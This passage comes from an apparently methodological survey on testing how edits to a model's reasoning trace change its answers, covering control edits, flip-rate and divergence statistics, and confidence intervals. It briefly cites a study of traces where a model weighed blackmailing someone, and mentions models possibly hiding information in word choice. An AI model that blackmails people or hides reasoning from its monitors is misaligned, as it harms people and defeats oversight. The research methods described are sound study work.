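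*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of edits within reasoning. They took single steps in mathematical reasoning and either deleted them, replaced them with filler of the same length ("Let me think..." followed by dots), or had another model paraphrase them. The outcomes were highly correlated across these edits, and in the vast majority of cases none of them meaningfully changed how often the model got the right answer. Deleting a step therefore did about as little as rewording it, but this gives only limited support to Yang and colleagues. Nikankin and colleagues left all the later steps in place and asked for the answer immediately, so those steps could supply whatever was missing, whereas in an answer-flip experiment the model has to write the later steps again. They also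 report this as a negative result, without rates. Deletion and filler disturbed the model's internal activations in later steps more than paraphrase did, so the edits were not equivalent even when they had similar effects on accuracy.

Length-matched filler is a useful control when an edit removes a large part of the reasoning. Without it, an effect of truncation could mean that the model depended on the content, or only that it depended on some reasoning being there. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares reasoning cut off halfway with reasoning whose missing part is replaced by neutral text of the same length, and finds that the content had a measurable but modest influence on the model's decisions.

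A claim about which part of a trace matters needs an unrelated edit as its control. *ROM* (2026) describes a method that detects overthinking and cuts the reasoning short at that point. Its controls remove the same share of the reasoning regardless of content, by cutting traces either at a fixed fraction of their length or at random points. Accuracy after the targeted cuts was 6.7 to 16.0 points higher than after the fixed cuts and 9.5 to 21.3 points higher than after the random ones. Comparing the method with uncut reasoning could not have shown that the choice of where to cut mattered. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) uses two controls of this type for whole traces. One keeps a random half of the steps, and the other supplies a trace from elsewhere.

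An unrelated edit used as a control also has to be as natural as the edit under study. Macar and colleagues changed sentences in traces where a model was deciding whether to blackmail someone or to report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context had effects close to zero, and the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacements that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail entirely. If the model generated the real edit but the experimenter wrote the control, this difference alone may explain the gap between their effects.

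### When the harmless edit does harm

The main objection to a paraphrase control is that paraphrasing can itself do harm. Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, a small preprint, studied whether rewriting a model's earlier reasoning as short notes makes it reason more briefly afterwards in tool-use tasks. The control was a paraphrase of the reasoning at 90% to 110% of its original word count. It worked well for the length of later reasoning, where the median change was +0.7% (95% interval −8.2% to +9.7%), but the number of successful runs fell from 68 of 69 to 59 of 69. In a larger set of runs, the short notes left success almost unchanged, at 166 of 174 compared with 165 for the original reasoning. Using the paraphrase as the baseline for success could therefore make short notes look helpful, when most of the gap would be damage done by the paraphrase. Hristov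 used only short notes that a language model judged faithful to the original, and paraphrases need the same check.

The paraphrases that lowered accuracy in the study by von Recum and colleagues kept the content of the originals, according to a manual comparison of 100 pairs, but they expressed less doubt. Sentences expressing doubt made up 15.3% of the untouched reasoning, 6.8% of the paraphrased text and 7.6% of the model's own continuation. Using these paraphrases as the control in that experiment would make an inserted false fact look harmless or even helpful, because the paraphrases themselves lowered accuracy.

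The problem may be partly the size of the paraphrase, which rewrote all the reasoning up to the cut, whereas the other six edits each changed or added a single step. But size can't be the whole explanation, because four of five models wrote about 60% less reasoning even when the paraphrase covered only the first tenth of the trace.

If the control itself does harm, its flip rate is too high and the gap between it and the real edit is too small. Yang and colleagues accept that this makes their test conservative. An edit that flips more answers than a paraphrase has passed a demanding test, but one that is no different from a paraphrase may still have an effect.

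A paraphrase cannot serve as a control if the hypothesis is that a model hides information in its choice of words, because paraphrasing removes the thing under study. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead uses paraphrasing as a test in its own right, keeping the word count about the same. Lanham and colleagues had earlier used paraphrasing as a test too.

An experimenter can get a gentler control by having the model write it. She restarts the model just before the step, samples many versions of the step, and keeps those that serve the same function as the original. These are in the model's own style, including its expressions of doubt, so they avoid both the flattening that von Recum and colleagues saw and the unnaturalness that Macar and colleagues warn about. From these, she can choose the versions that change about as many tokens as the real edit.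 She should use several, because 100 continuations from one rewording measure only the effect of that rewording. If their flip rate is still well above the no-edit rate, she should report that gap too, so that readers can see how demanding the control was.

### The deleted checking script

Suppose the experimenter adds two more arms to the checking-script example, each with 100 continuations (the numbers are again invented). Deleting the script and its output flips 34 of 100 answers.

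| Claim | Control | What she runs | Flips in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the check changes answers more often than chance does | Unedited rerun | Keeps the script and its output | 20 |
| Losing the check matters more than a disturbance to the text | Harmless edit | Rewords the script, with the same tests and the same output | 25 |
| The check matters more than other steps do | Unrelated edit | Keeps the script and deletes another step of equal length | 31 |

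The gaps are 14, 9 and 3 points. The standard error of a gap between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which comes to 6.2, 6.4 and 6.6 points here. Only the first gap is more than two standard errors from zero. So deleting the check changed answers on this problem, but the experiment does not settle the other two claims. A gap of 9 points with a standard error of 6.4 is compatible with both no difference and a difference of 20 points.

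The right control depends on what the researcher wants to learn. If a company wants to know whether answers will change when it strips checks from its agent's history to save money, unedited reruns are enough, because the effects of changing the history's length and wording are part of what it wants to measure. To show that the model relied on the test result, a researcher needs the harmless edit as a control. To show that people monitoring a model's reasoning should pay more attention to checks than to other steps, she needs the unrelated deletion, preferably repeated with several different steps.

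She also has to decide what counts as the check. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), a study of software agents, deletes reasoning text, tool outputs, or both as separate conditions. Deleting only the output of the checking script would leave a test with no result, and the model might run the test again or continue as if it had passed. Deleting the script as well removes the reminder that there was something to test. Each version needs a control that removes the same kind of text, so deleting the script's output should be compared with deleting a different output.

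The script and its output come last in the prefix, so deleting them leaves no strange wording for the model to react to. The harmless edit is therefore a less important control here than it would be for a planted error. The unrelated deletion is harder to do well because it removes a step from the middle. The text on either side may then no longer fit together, which could itself cause flips.

The opposite bias can occur when the remaining text still contains what the deleted step said. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) scores how much each tool contributes to an agent's answer by removing it. A sensor-reading tool scored 1.86 when the experimenters reran the chain of tools without it, but only 0.55 when they just deleted its recorded output, because the outputs of later tools still contained the information. Similarly, deleting the step that derives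 a formula may change nothing if the checking script repeats the formula two lines later. The unrelated deletion would then appear to have too little effect, making the check seem special by comparison.

The experimenter can avoid both problems by treating the other step as she treated the script. She cuts the trace just after that step, samples continuations with and without it, and compares the two excess flip rates. The prefix then ends with the step, so no later text in it can repeat the step's content. This requires a second set of unedited reruns at the new position.

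## Choosing what to compute from the samples

The flip rates in the checking-script example compare every continuation with the recorded answer. Other statistics can be computed from the same samples, and the choice can decide whether an edit appears to matter. Four are common:

- **Disagreement between draws:** how often one edited and one unedited continuation end in different answers.
- **Change in the recorded answer's probability:** how much more or less often continuations end in the recorded answer after the edit.
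- **Change in the majority answer:** whether the most common answer differs between the two arms.
- **Divergence:** a distance between the two whole distributions of answers.

The table applies all four to invented edits. It uses true probabilities, so none of the differences come from sampling noise. The recorded answer is the first one listed. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no answer in common.

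| Answer probabilities (%), unedited → edited | Excess disagreement | Recorded answer's probability | Majority answer | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 → 60/40 | +12 points | −20 points | Same | 0.024 |
| 50/50 → 70/30 | 0 | +20 points | Tie broken | 0.021 |
| 80/20 → 95/5 | −9 points | +15 points | Same | 0.027 |
| 52/48 → 48/52 | +0.2 points | −4 points | Changes | 0.0008 |
| 80/20/0 → 80/0/20 | +4 points | 0 | Same | 0.139 |

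### Disagreement between two draws

The cheapest design runs each problem once with the edit and once without it, and counts how often the two answers differ. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the first has probability p without the edit and q with it. An unedited and an edited draw disagree when one gives the first answer and the other gives the second:

disagreement after the edit = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

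Two unedited draws disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) = 2p − 2p². Subtracting this no-edit rate leaves

excess disagreement = (q − p) − 2p(q − p) = (q − p)(1 − 2p).

So the true shift, q − p, is multiplied by a factor that does not depend on the edit. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the draws disagree 44% of the time, compared with 32% without the edit. The excess is 12 points, although the edit changed the probability by 20 points.

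The factor is zero at p = 0.5. Samples from before and after the edit then disagree half the time whatever the edit does, so even an edit that makes the model certain of one answer produces no excess. If the edit makes the model more likely to give the answer it already favored, the excess is negative. For example, moving p from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers disagreement from 32% to 23%, and a researcher who expects effects to be positive might dismiss this drop as noise.

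The blind spot affects problems with mixed answers, which researchers often study. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For a problem in that range with only two possible answers, excess disagreement at the start of the trace would show at most half of any shift. They compared whole distributions, using 100 sampled continuations per condition, so this blind spot doesn't affect their results.

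With at least two continuations per arm, the experimenter can remove the blind spot. She measures how often edited continuations disagree with each other, averages this with the no-edit rate, and subtracts the average from the disagreement between arms:

p + q − 2pq − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

For the shift from 0.8 to 0.6, this gives 44% − (32% + 48%)/2 = 4%, or 0.2². It also gives 4% for the shift from 0.5 to 0.7, which the simple excess missed. If she never pairs a continuation with itself when computing the within-arm rates, the estimate averages zero when the edit has no effect. The measure also works for more than two answers, where it equals half the sum of the squared changes in probability. Its main drawback is that it doesn't show the direction of the change.

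### Comparing both arms with a fixed answer

Comparing every continuation with the same recorded answer gives a flip rate of 1 − p without the edit and 1 − q with it. The excess flip rate is p − q, which is the full 20 points. Because the recorded answer is held constant, its randomness no longer reduces the measured difference.

The dilution returns when the experimenter averages over traces. In traces that recorded the common answer, the edit that lowers its probability from 0.8 to 0.6 adds 20 points of flips. In traces that recorded the rare answer, the same edit makes that answer more likely, so it removes 20 points of flips. If original runs restart from this prefix, 80% of them record the common answer, and the average excess is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12 points, the same as for independent draws.

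In a balanced set of traces, the effect can cancel out. Suppose half the traces ended in the correct answer and half in a single wrong one, and that deleting the check lowers the probability of the correct answer by 20 points in all of them. The flip rate rises by 20 points in the first half and falls by 20 in the second, so the overall excess is zero. Bogdan and colleagues had a balanced set, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten problems, but their main measure was a divergence, which can't cancel because it is never negative.

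A simple way to avoid the problem is to measure how often one fixed answer, usually the correct one, appears across all the traces, regardless of each trace's recorded answer. With the correct answer as the target, the deletion in this example lowers accuracy by 20 points in both groups, so the average is also 20. Reporting the two groups separately also works.

Average accuracy can still miss two kinds of effect. An edit that helps on some problems and hurts on others can leave average accuracy unchanged. An edit that moves the model from one wrong answer to another, as in the last row of the table above, doesn't affect the probability of the correct answer. Detecting either one requires a statistic that measures the size of a change regardless of its direction.

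### The majority answer

Taking the most common answer from several continuations removes sampling noise when one answer is well ahead, but does very little near a tie. With two possible answers, if the leading one has a probability of 55%, two unedited batches of three continuations have different majority answers 49% of the time. With 101 continuations in each batch, they still differ 26% of the time. If both answers have a probability of exactly 50%, the majorities differ half the time at any odd batch size.

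The size of the measured effect also depends on the number of continuations. The next table uses the edit that moves p from 0.8 to 0.6 and compares the majority answers of two batches.

| Continuations per batch | Majorities differ, no edit | Majorities differ, edit in one batch | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 44% | 12 points |
| 3 | 19% | 38% | 20 points |
| 11 | 2% | 25% | 23 points |
| 101 | about 0% | 2% | 2 points |

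The edit is the same in every row, and it doesn't change the leading answer. In small batches, the weaker lead of 60% is sometimes lost by chance, which counts as a flip, while large batches identify the leading answer correctly in both arms. The opposite happens for the edit from 52% to 48%, a tiny shift that would count as a flip every time given enough continuations.

Flip rates are therefore not directly comparable between studies that vote over different numbers of continuations. Yang and colleagues used the majority of three answers to compute their flip rates on the medical cases, following the protocol of the study they were re-examining. Majority flips are the right statistic when a deployed system votes over a fixed number of samples, since they measure how often its output would change. But they discard most of the information in the counts about whether an edit affected the model.

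### Distances between answer distributions

Write P(*a*) and Q(*a*) for the probabilities of answer *a* without and with the edit. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*a*) ln[P(*a*)/Q(*a*)].

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Swapping P and Q usually changes its value, so a study has to state which arm comes first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each arm with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

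JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

This is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. Authors who use base-2 logarithms report the same maximum as 1 bit.

A JSD of 0.024 means little to most readers, but Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) show how to convert it into a number of answers in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*. Suppose someone knows both distributions and receives a batch of answers from one of them. With natural logarithms, ln(1/ε)/JSD answers are enough to identify the source with an error rate of at most ε, though fewer may do. For a JSD of 0.024 and an error rate of 5%, that is about 125 answers. For two distributions with nothing in common, it is about four.

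#### Why the estimates are too high

A divergence cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the two arms have the same share of every answer. Two finite samples almost never match exactly, even when the edit has no effect. Chance differences in either direction raise the estimate, so they don't average out over many positions or problems.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derive the size of this bias while studying how banks detect shifts in their credit-risk models. For m possible answers, n₁ unedited continuations and n₂ edited ones, the expected KL divergence with no effect is approximately

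(m − 1)/2 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

With five answers and 100 continuations per arm, this is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The expected JSD is a quarter of that, 0.01. They checked the formula on 10,000 pairs of simulated samples with ten categories and found an average KL divergence of 0.0091, against a prediction of 0.0090. (The paper gives the sample size as 500, but both figures match the formula for 1,000.)

A KL divergence of 0.04 could thus be pure noise at one position and a real effect at another where only two answers occur and the expected noise is 0.01. Filtering can also add noise by leaving fewer continuations in one arm. With 100 continuations in one arm and ten in the other, the formula gives an expected noise of 0.22 for five answers. The approximation is poor for so few continuations, but positions where fewer survive the filter will tend to look more important. Bogdan and colleagues warn that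 their filtered estimates vary widely when fewer than about ten continuations remain.

Some authors report the square root of the JSD because it behaves like an ordinary distance, but its noise shrinks more slowly as the sample size grows. According to *Permutation Jensen-Shannon distance* (2022), the expected JSD between two samples from the same source is inversely proportional to the sample size, so quadrupling the sample size only halves its square root.

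Absolute differences in accuracy have the same bias. With p = 0.8 in both arms and 100 continuations in each, the average difference is zero if the sign is kept, but 4.5 percentage points if it is dropped.

Entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are, is biased in the other direction when estimated from samples, because a sample tends to miss rare answers and so looks more concentrated than the distribution it came from. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) puts the shortfall in entropy at about (m − 1)/(2n) for m outcomes and n draws.

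Statistics built from such estimates can also change with the number of samples. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, sampled answers after each step of a model's reasoning on school-level word problems and called a trace monotone if the entropy of the answers never rose. The share of monotone traces was 84% with three samples per step, 74% with five and 70% with ten, although memory errors removed about 30% of the problems from the ten-sample run. Entropy can take only three values with three samples, so that run probably missed many small rises. Monotone and other traces differed in accuracy by 21 to 23 points at all three sample sizes, but the share of monotone traces can't be interpreted without the sample size.

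#### Answers that appear in only one arm

KL divergence has a further problem with rare answers. If an answer occurs in the first arm but never in the second, the formula divides by zero and the result is infinite. This is common, since an answer with a true probability of 2% is missing from a sample of 100 continuations 13% of the time. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) finds that the direct estimate has infinite bias, because an infinite result is always possible.

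The usual fix is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count. The choice of constant can determine the result. Suppose the unedited arm gives 95 continuations with one answer and five with another, and all 100 edited continuations give the first answer. The KL divergence from the unedited to the edited arm is 0.26 after adding 0.01 to each count, 0.08 after adding 0.5, and 0.06 after adding 1. A study that smooths its counts should report the constant and show that its conclusions hold with a different one.

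The JSD, which is 0.018 in this example, needs no smoothing because the average distribution M includes every answer that occurs in either arm. The approximation for its noise still depends on adequate counts, and Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected observations in every category. With ten categories and 200 observations per sample, they found that a nominal 5% test gave up to 7.1% false positives for KL divergence and about 4.3% for JSD. The JSD test also detected a real shift less often than the KL test (27% of the time against 32%), though some of that gap must come from the KL test's higher false-positive rate.

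When counts are small, the experimenter can merge categories or use a permutation test. Open-ended mathematics problems, for example, often produce many wrong answers that appear once each, and she can merge these into a single "other" category. She should choose the merging rule before she compares the arms. After merging, the comparison can't detect any shift among the merged answers.

#### A permutation null

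A permutation test measures the noise directly, with no formula. If the edit had no effect, the labels "edited" and "unedited" would be arbitrary. The experimenter pools the answers from both arms, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the divergence. After 10,000 repetitions she has the range of values that chance alone produces. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the real one)/(1 + number of shuffles).

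For the checking-script example, with 80 and 66 recorded answers out of 100, the JSD is 0.0125. Chance alone would produce about 0.0025 on average, and about 4% of shuffles give a JSD at least as large as the observed one. The same shuffles give the same p-value for the absolute difference in flip rates, because with two answers and equal arms a larger difference always means a larger JSD. The divergence therefore adds nothing here, though it can when there are more than two answers or when the experimenter combines problems in which the effect goes in different directions.

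The average over the shuffles is also an estimate of the bias. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, a neuroscience study, estimates the bias of a related measure this way, using 100 shuffles per cell. Subtracting the average makes positions with different numbers of answers easier to compare. The corrected value can be negative, and rounding negative values up to zero would bring back some of the bias.

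Yang and colleagues used this test to compare edited prompts with repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt, with ten answers per arm. They shuffled answers only within each medical case and averaged the JSD over 100 cases. Although the gender swap produced almost the same average JSD in both Llama models on the question about managing at home, about 0.02 bits, it was significant only for the larger model. The larger model's answers varied less, so its average JSD after shuffling was less than half the smaller model's.

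If all 20 answers to a case are the same, every shuffle gives a JSD of zero and the case has no influence on the test. Depending on the edit, question and model, between 7 and 80 of their 100 cases had at least one answer that differed from the rest.

### When exact probabilities are available

Yang and colleagues recommend divergences over flip rates, based partly on a simulation. They started from the log-odds of a "yes", ln[p/(1 − p)], that the Llama models gave for each medical case. They added the same kind of random noise to these log-odds in both the control and edited arms, and added a second random shift in the edited arm to represent the effect of the edit. They calculated KL divergence and JSD from the resulting probabilities, and flip rates from single yes-or-no answers drawn with those probabilities. They simulated 1,000 experiments for each setting.

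For the smaller model and the question of whether the patient needed a visit, the divergences detected the edit almost every time once its effect was large enough. The flip rate detected it only about 5% of the time, which is the test's false positive rate. For the question on resources, where nearly every original answer was "yes", the divergences remained sensitive to the edit.

The simulation shows that flip rates can miss real effects, but its design favours the divergences in two ways. The first is that the simulated edit has no consistent direction. Suppose p is 0.9 and the edit adds 1 to the log-odds in half the cases and subtracts 1 in the rest. The probability becomes 0.96 or 0.77, averaging 0.86. By the formula for independent draws, the excess disagreement is only 2.8 points, even though the edit changed the probability in every case. An edit that pushed all cases the same way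 would be much easier to detect from flips, except near p = 0.5.

The divergences' other advantage is that they use exact probabilities, while the flip rate uses one draw from each distribution. If an answer's probability falls from 95% to 85%, the divergences use the full change, but single draws before and after will usually give the same answer. Much of the gap in power may therefore come from this difference in information rather than from the choice of formula.

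The same pattern appears in real data when the model answers immediately. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen models whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. On 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's answers flipped 0.3 percentage points more often after the swap than after a paraphrase (p = 0.093), while the difference in JSD was much clearer (p = 0.00002). The swap rarely changed an answer because it moved the log-odds by about 0.5, and the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20. On the MedQA exam questions, JSD and flip rates led to the same conclusions about the gender swap. The p-values for JSD were 0.29 for the smaller model and 0.016 for the larger one.

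Exact answer probabilities are rarely available when a model reasons at length. If the model answers immediately, a single calculation of its next-token probabilities gives the whole distribution of answers. After a chain of thought, those probabilities apply only to that chain, which usually already determines the answer. The distribution across all possible chains therefore has to be estimated by sampling.

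Forcing an answer straight after the edit gives exact probabilities, but for what the model would answer if it stopped there, not for what it would answer after reasoning further. Bogdan and colleagues describe a trace in which the model has to find how many binary digits a hexadecimal number has. It is heading for the wrong answer, 20, until the 13th sentence, where it proposes converting the number to decimal first. Accuracy rises sharply at that sentence when the model continues to the end, but not when it is forced to answer immediately, because it has not yet done the conversion. Yang and colleagues note that next-token probabilities are not meaningful for open-ended generation, and that the providers of some models don't release them.

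A divergence estimated from sampled continuations lacks the exactness that gave it a large advantage in the simulation. For most questions, the change in the probability of one answer, chosen in advance, is a better main result. It has a direction, is easy to interpret, and averages zero when the edit has no effect, and its uncertainty is easy to calculate. A divergence with a permutation test is a useful addition when the edit might lead the model to give an answer that nobody predicted.

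## Putting a confidence interval on a flip count

So far, the intervals in the checking-script example have extended about two standard errors on either side of the observed flip rate. Statisticians call these Wald intervals. They work acceptably for 20 flips in 100 continuations but badly for one flip in eight.

For one problem and one edited position, continuations drawn with fresh random numbers are independent, so the number of answer flips behaves like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. Pooling continuations from several problems breaks this assumption and requires other methods.

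### Where the textbook interval fails

For x flips in n continuations, write p̂ = x/n for the observed rate. The 95% Wald interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

This method's weakness is that it estimates the noise from the observed flip rate. If none of eight continuations flips, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that eight draws are enough to show the answer never changes. The standard error is also zero if all eight flip. With one flip in eight, the interval runs from −10% to 35%, which includes impossible negative rates.

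If the true flip rate is 5%, eight continuations contain no flips 66% of the time, and the interval misses the true rate whenever this happens. An interval meant to contain the true rate in 95% of experiments therefore contains it in at most 34%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the failure by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, whose title refers to the central limit theorem, which justifies the Wald interval for large samples. They drew true rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated thousands of small evaluations, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 observations, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used twelve fixed rates from 2% to 98%, most of them far from 50%, and found that the interval contained the true rate 69% of the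 time with 15 observations, 80% with 30 and 91% with 100.

The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times to see how much the result varies, has the same problem. If none of the eight continuations flipped, no resample contains a flip either. Both papers advise against the bootstrap for small samples.

### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the noise at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. It contains every rate p that satisfies

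|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the limits:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For one flip in eight, this gives 2% to 47%. The midpoint of the interval is about 25%, compared with the observed rate of 12.5%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the midpoint as a weighted average of the observed rate and one half, roughly what the experimenter would get by adding two flips and two non-flips to the data. The Agresti–Coull interval uses this adjustment as a shortcut for mental arithmetic. It treats one flip in eight as three in twelve and applies the Wald formula, which gives about 0% to 50%.

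D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the Wilson interval for repeated runs of a computer-using agent on one task from a fixed starting state, which is a very similar case.

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval comes from exact binomial probabilities. If x is the observed number of flips, the upper limit is the flip rate at which x or fewer flips would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the flip rate at which x or more would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, but it is usually wider than necessary.

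A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing the experimenter's beliefs about the flip rate before she sees any data. If she treats all rates as equally likely, her beliefs after x flips in n trials follow a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. The Jeffreys interval replaces each added 1 with ½. Given the prior and the data, the true rate lies inside such an interval with 95% probability. The 95% in an ordinary confidence interval refers to repeated experiments, although people often read it as this probability too.

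| Flips | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 8 | 0–0% | 0–32% | 0–37% | 0–34% |
| 1 in 8 | −10–35% | 2–47% | 0–53% | 3–48% |
| 0 in 100 | 0–0% | 0–4% | 0–4% | 0–4% |
| 20 in 100 | 12–28% | 13–29% | 13–29% | 13–29% |

Avoiding the Wald interval matters much more than choosing among the last three columns. In Arawjo's simulations, the Wilson interval contained the true value 95.3% of the time on average and 90.8% in the worst case. The Jeffreys interval did about as well (95.6% and 89.0%). Clopper–Pearson averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95%, but its intervals were about a tenth wider than Wilson's.

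Wilson is therefore a sensible default for reporting a flip rate. Clopper–Pearson is better when someone will rely on a limit, such as the claim that stripping checks from an agent's history changes fewer than 5% of its answers on some task. The Beta distribution is convenient for estimating the uncertainty of a quantity calculated from several rates, because the experimenter can draw random values of each rate and repeat the calculation for every draw.

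### When nothing flips

If the true flip rate is p, the probability of no flips in n continuations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce no flips at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

If no continuation flips, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the flip rate is 31% for eight continuations and 3% for 100. So an experimenter who edits a trace, samples eight continuations and sees no flips can't rule out a flip rate of 30%.

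These limits are lower than the 37% and 4% in the table because they are one-sided. The table's intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but a flip rate can't be below zero, so when nothing flips it is reasonable to allow the whole 5% at the upper end.

The exact formula is the right one here. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that Wilson's coverage looks better for two-sided intervals than for one-sided ones. For no flips in eight, Wilson's formula with the one-sided value z = 1.645 gives an upper limit of 25%. But a true rate of 25% produces no flips in eight about 10% of the time, twice the intended 5% error rate.

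*Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how often language models showed certain protective behaviours in one scenario, ran each condition 30 times and reported a Wilson interval for every count. When a behaviour appeared in none of the 30 runs, the interval's upper limit was still 11.4%. The paper warns that its intervals describe only the variation between runs of that scenario and don't support conclusions about other scenarios. Likewise, an interval from a single trace doesn't support conclusions about other traces.

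An upper limit on the flip rate after an edit does not by itself limit the edit's effect, because the flip rate without the edit is also uncertain.

### The difference between the arms

In the checking-script example, the answer flipped in 20 of 100 unedited continuations and in 34 of 100 after the deletion. The quantity of interest is the excess flip rate, so it needs its own confidence interval.

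Robert Newcombe's method builds one from the two Wilson intervals. Call the edited rate p₁, with Wilson limits l₁ and u₁, and the unedited rate p₂, with limits l₂ and u₂. The limits for the difference are

lower = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²).

The lower limit combines the distances from each rate to the Wilson limit nearer the other rate, and the upper limit combines the distances to the Wilson limits farther away. The Wilson intervals are 25.5% to 43.7% for the edited arm and 13.3% to 28.9% for the unedited arm. The difference is 14 points, with an interval from about 2 to 26 points. The usual test for two proportions gives p ≈ 0.03. The deletion probably changed answers on this problem, but the effect could be anywhere from trivial to large.

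For the other two controls, the same calculation gives −4 to 21 points for the deletion compared with rewording the script, and −10 to 16 points compared with deleting another step.

If each arm has eight continuations and none flip, the confidence interval for the difference in flip rates runs from −32 to +32 percentage points. With 100 continuations in each arm and still no flips, it runs from about −4 to +4, so only the larger experiment supports a claim that the edit made little difference.

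Bowyer and colleagues mention Newcombe's method but call it harder to implement, and recommend a Bayesian interval instead. The experimenter draws a few thousand values from each arm's Beta distribution, subtracts them in pairs, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. In the example, this also gives an interval of about 2 to 26 points, along with a probability of about 99% that the deletion raised the flip rate. Either method will do, though Newcombe's needs only a calculator and gives the same answer each time.

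#### Why overlapping intervals mislead

The two Wilson intervals overlap between 25.5% and 28.9%, but the interval for the difference excludes zero. A reader comparing the error bars by eye would probably conclude that the edit had no clear effect. Arawjo lists this kind of comparison as a common practice and says it "does not answer the question".

Requiring two confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for a difference between flip rates, because the gap must exceed both margins of error added together. Independent errors partly cancel, and two estimates missing by their full margins in opposite directions is much rarer than one such miss. With standard errors of 4.0 and 4.7 points, Wald intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (4.0 + 4.7), or about 17 points. The difference has a standard error of only 6.2 points, so a gap of about 12 is enough for significance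 at the 5% level. When the two standard errors are equal, requiring separate intervals amounts to testing at the 0.6% level, and many real effects fail that test.

The opposite mistake is to check whether the no-edit rate lies inside the edited arm's interval, which treats the no-edit rate as known exactly. If the two rates have equal standard errors, this check produces a false positive about 17% of the time.

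### Fisher's test and McNemar's test

Fisher's exact test suits two independent arms with small counts. It holds the total number of flips fixed and calculates how often randomly splitting the continuations into two arms would produce a gap at least as unlikely as the observed one. With equal arms and two outcomes, this is the permutation test run over every possible shuffle. For the checking-script example, it gives p ≈ 0.04.

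The difference between tests is larger in small samples. Suppose none of eight unedited continuations flip and four of eight edited ones do. The usual test for two proportions gives p = 0.02, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.08. One more flip in the edited arm would lower Fisher's p-value to 0.03.

Bowyer and colleagues call Fisher's test overly conservative, and the exact probabilities support this. With eight continuations per arm and a true flip rate of 20% in both, it gives a false positive only 0.4% of the time. But the usual test can give too many, with false positives 7.7% of the time when both flip rates are 50%. An experimenter whose conclusion depends on the choice of test should draw more continuations.

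McNemar's test is for paired data and uses only the pairs in which one member flipped and the other didn't. If the edit has no effect, either member of such a pair is equally likely to be the one that flipped. The test is exact when it uses binomial probabilities. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a library for comparing model evaluations, uses the exact version below 25 such pairs and an approximation above that.

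In an ordinary answer-flip experiment, the 17th edited continuation has no connection to the 17th unedited one. If the experimenter pairs continuations by list position, the p-value depends on the order of the list. For the checking-script counts, reshuffling one arm would typically give p-values between about 0.02 and 0.06.

The draws are paired if each edited continuation shares its random numbers with one unedited continuation. Suppose that in such an experiment 15 pairs flip in both arms, 19 flip only after the deletion and five flip only without it. The totals are still 34 and 20, but the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.007. Pairing lowers the p-value because the 15 shared flips cancel. In practice the gain may be small, because once the two texts diverge the same random numbers apply to different choices, and the numerical noise that Matteson measured further weakens the correlation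 between the arms. McNemar's test also applies when a study runs each problem once with the edit and once without, since the runs are then paired by problem.

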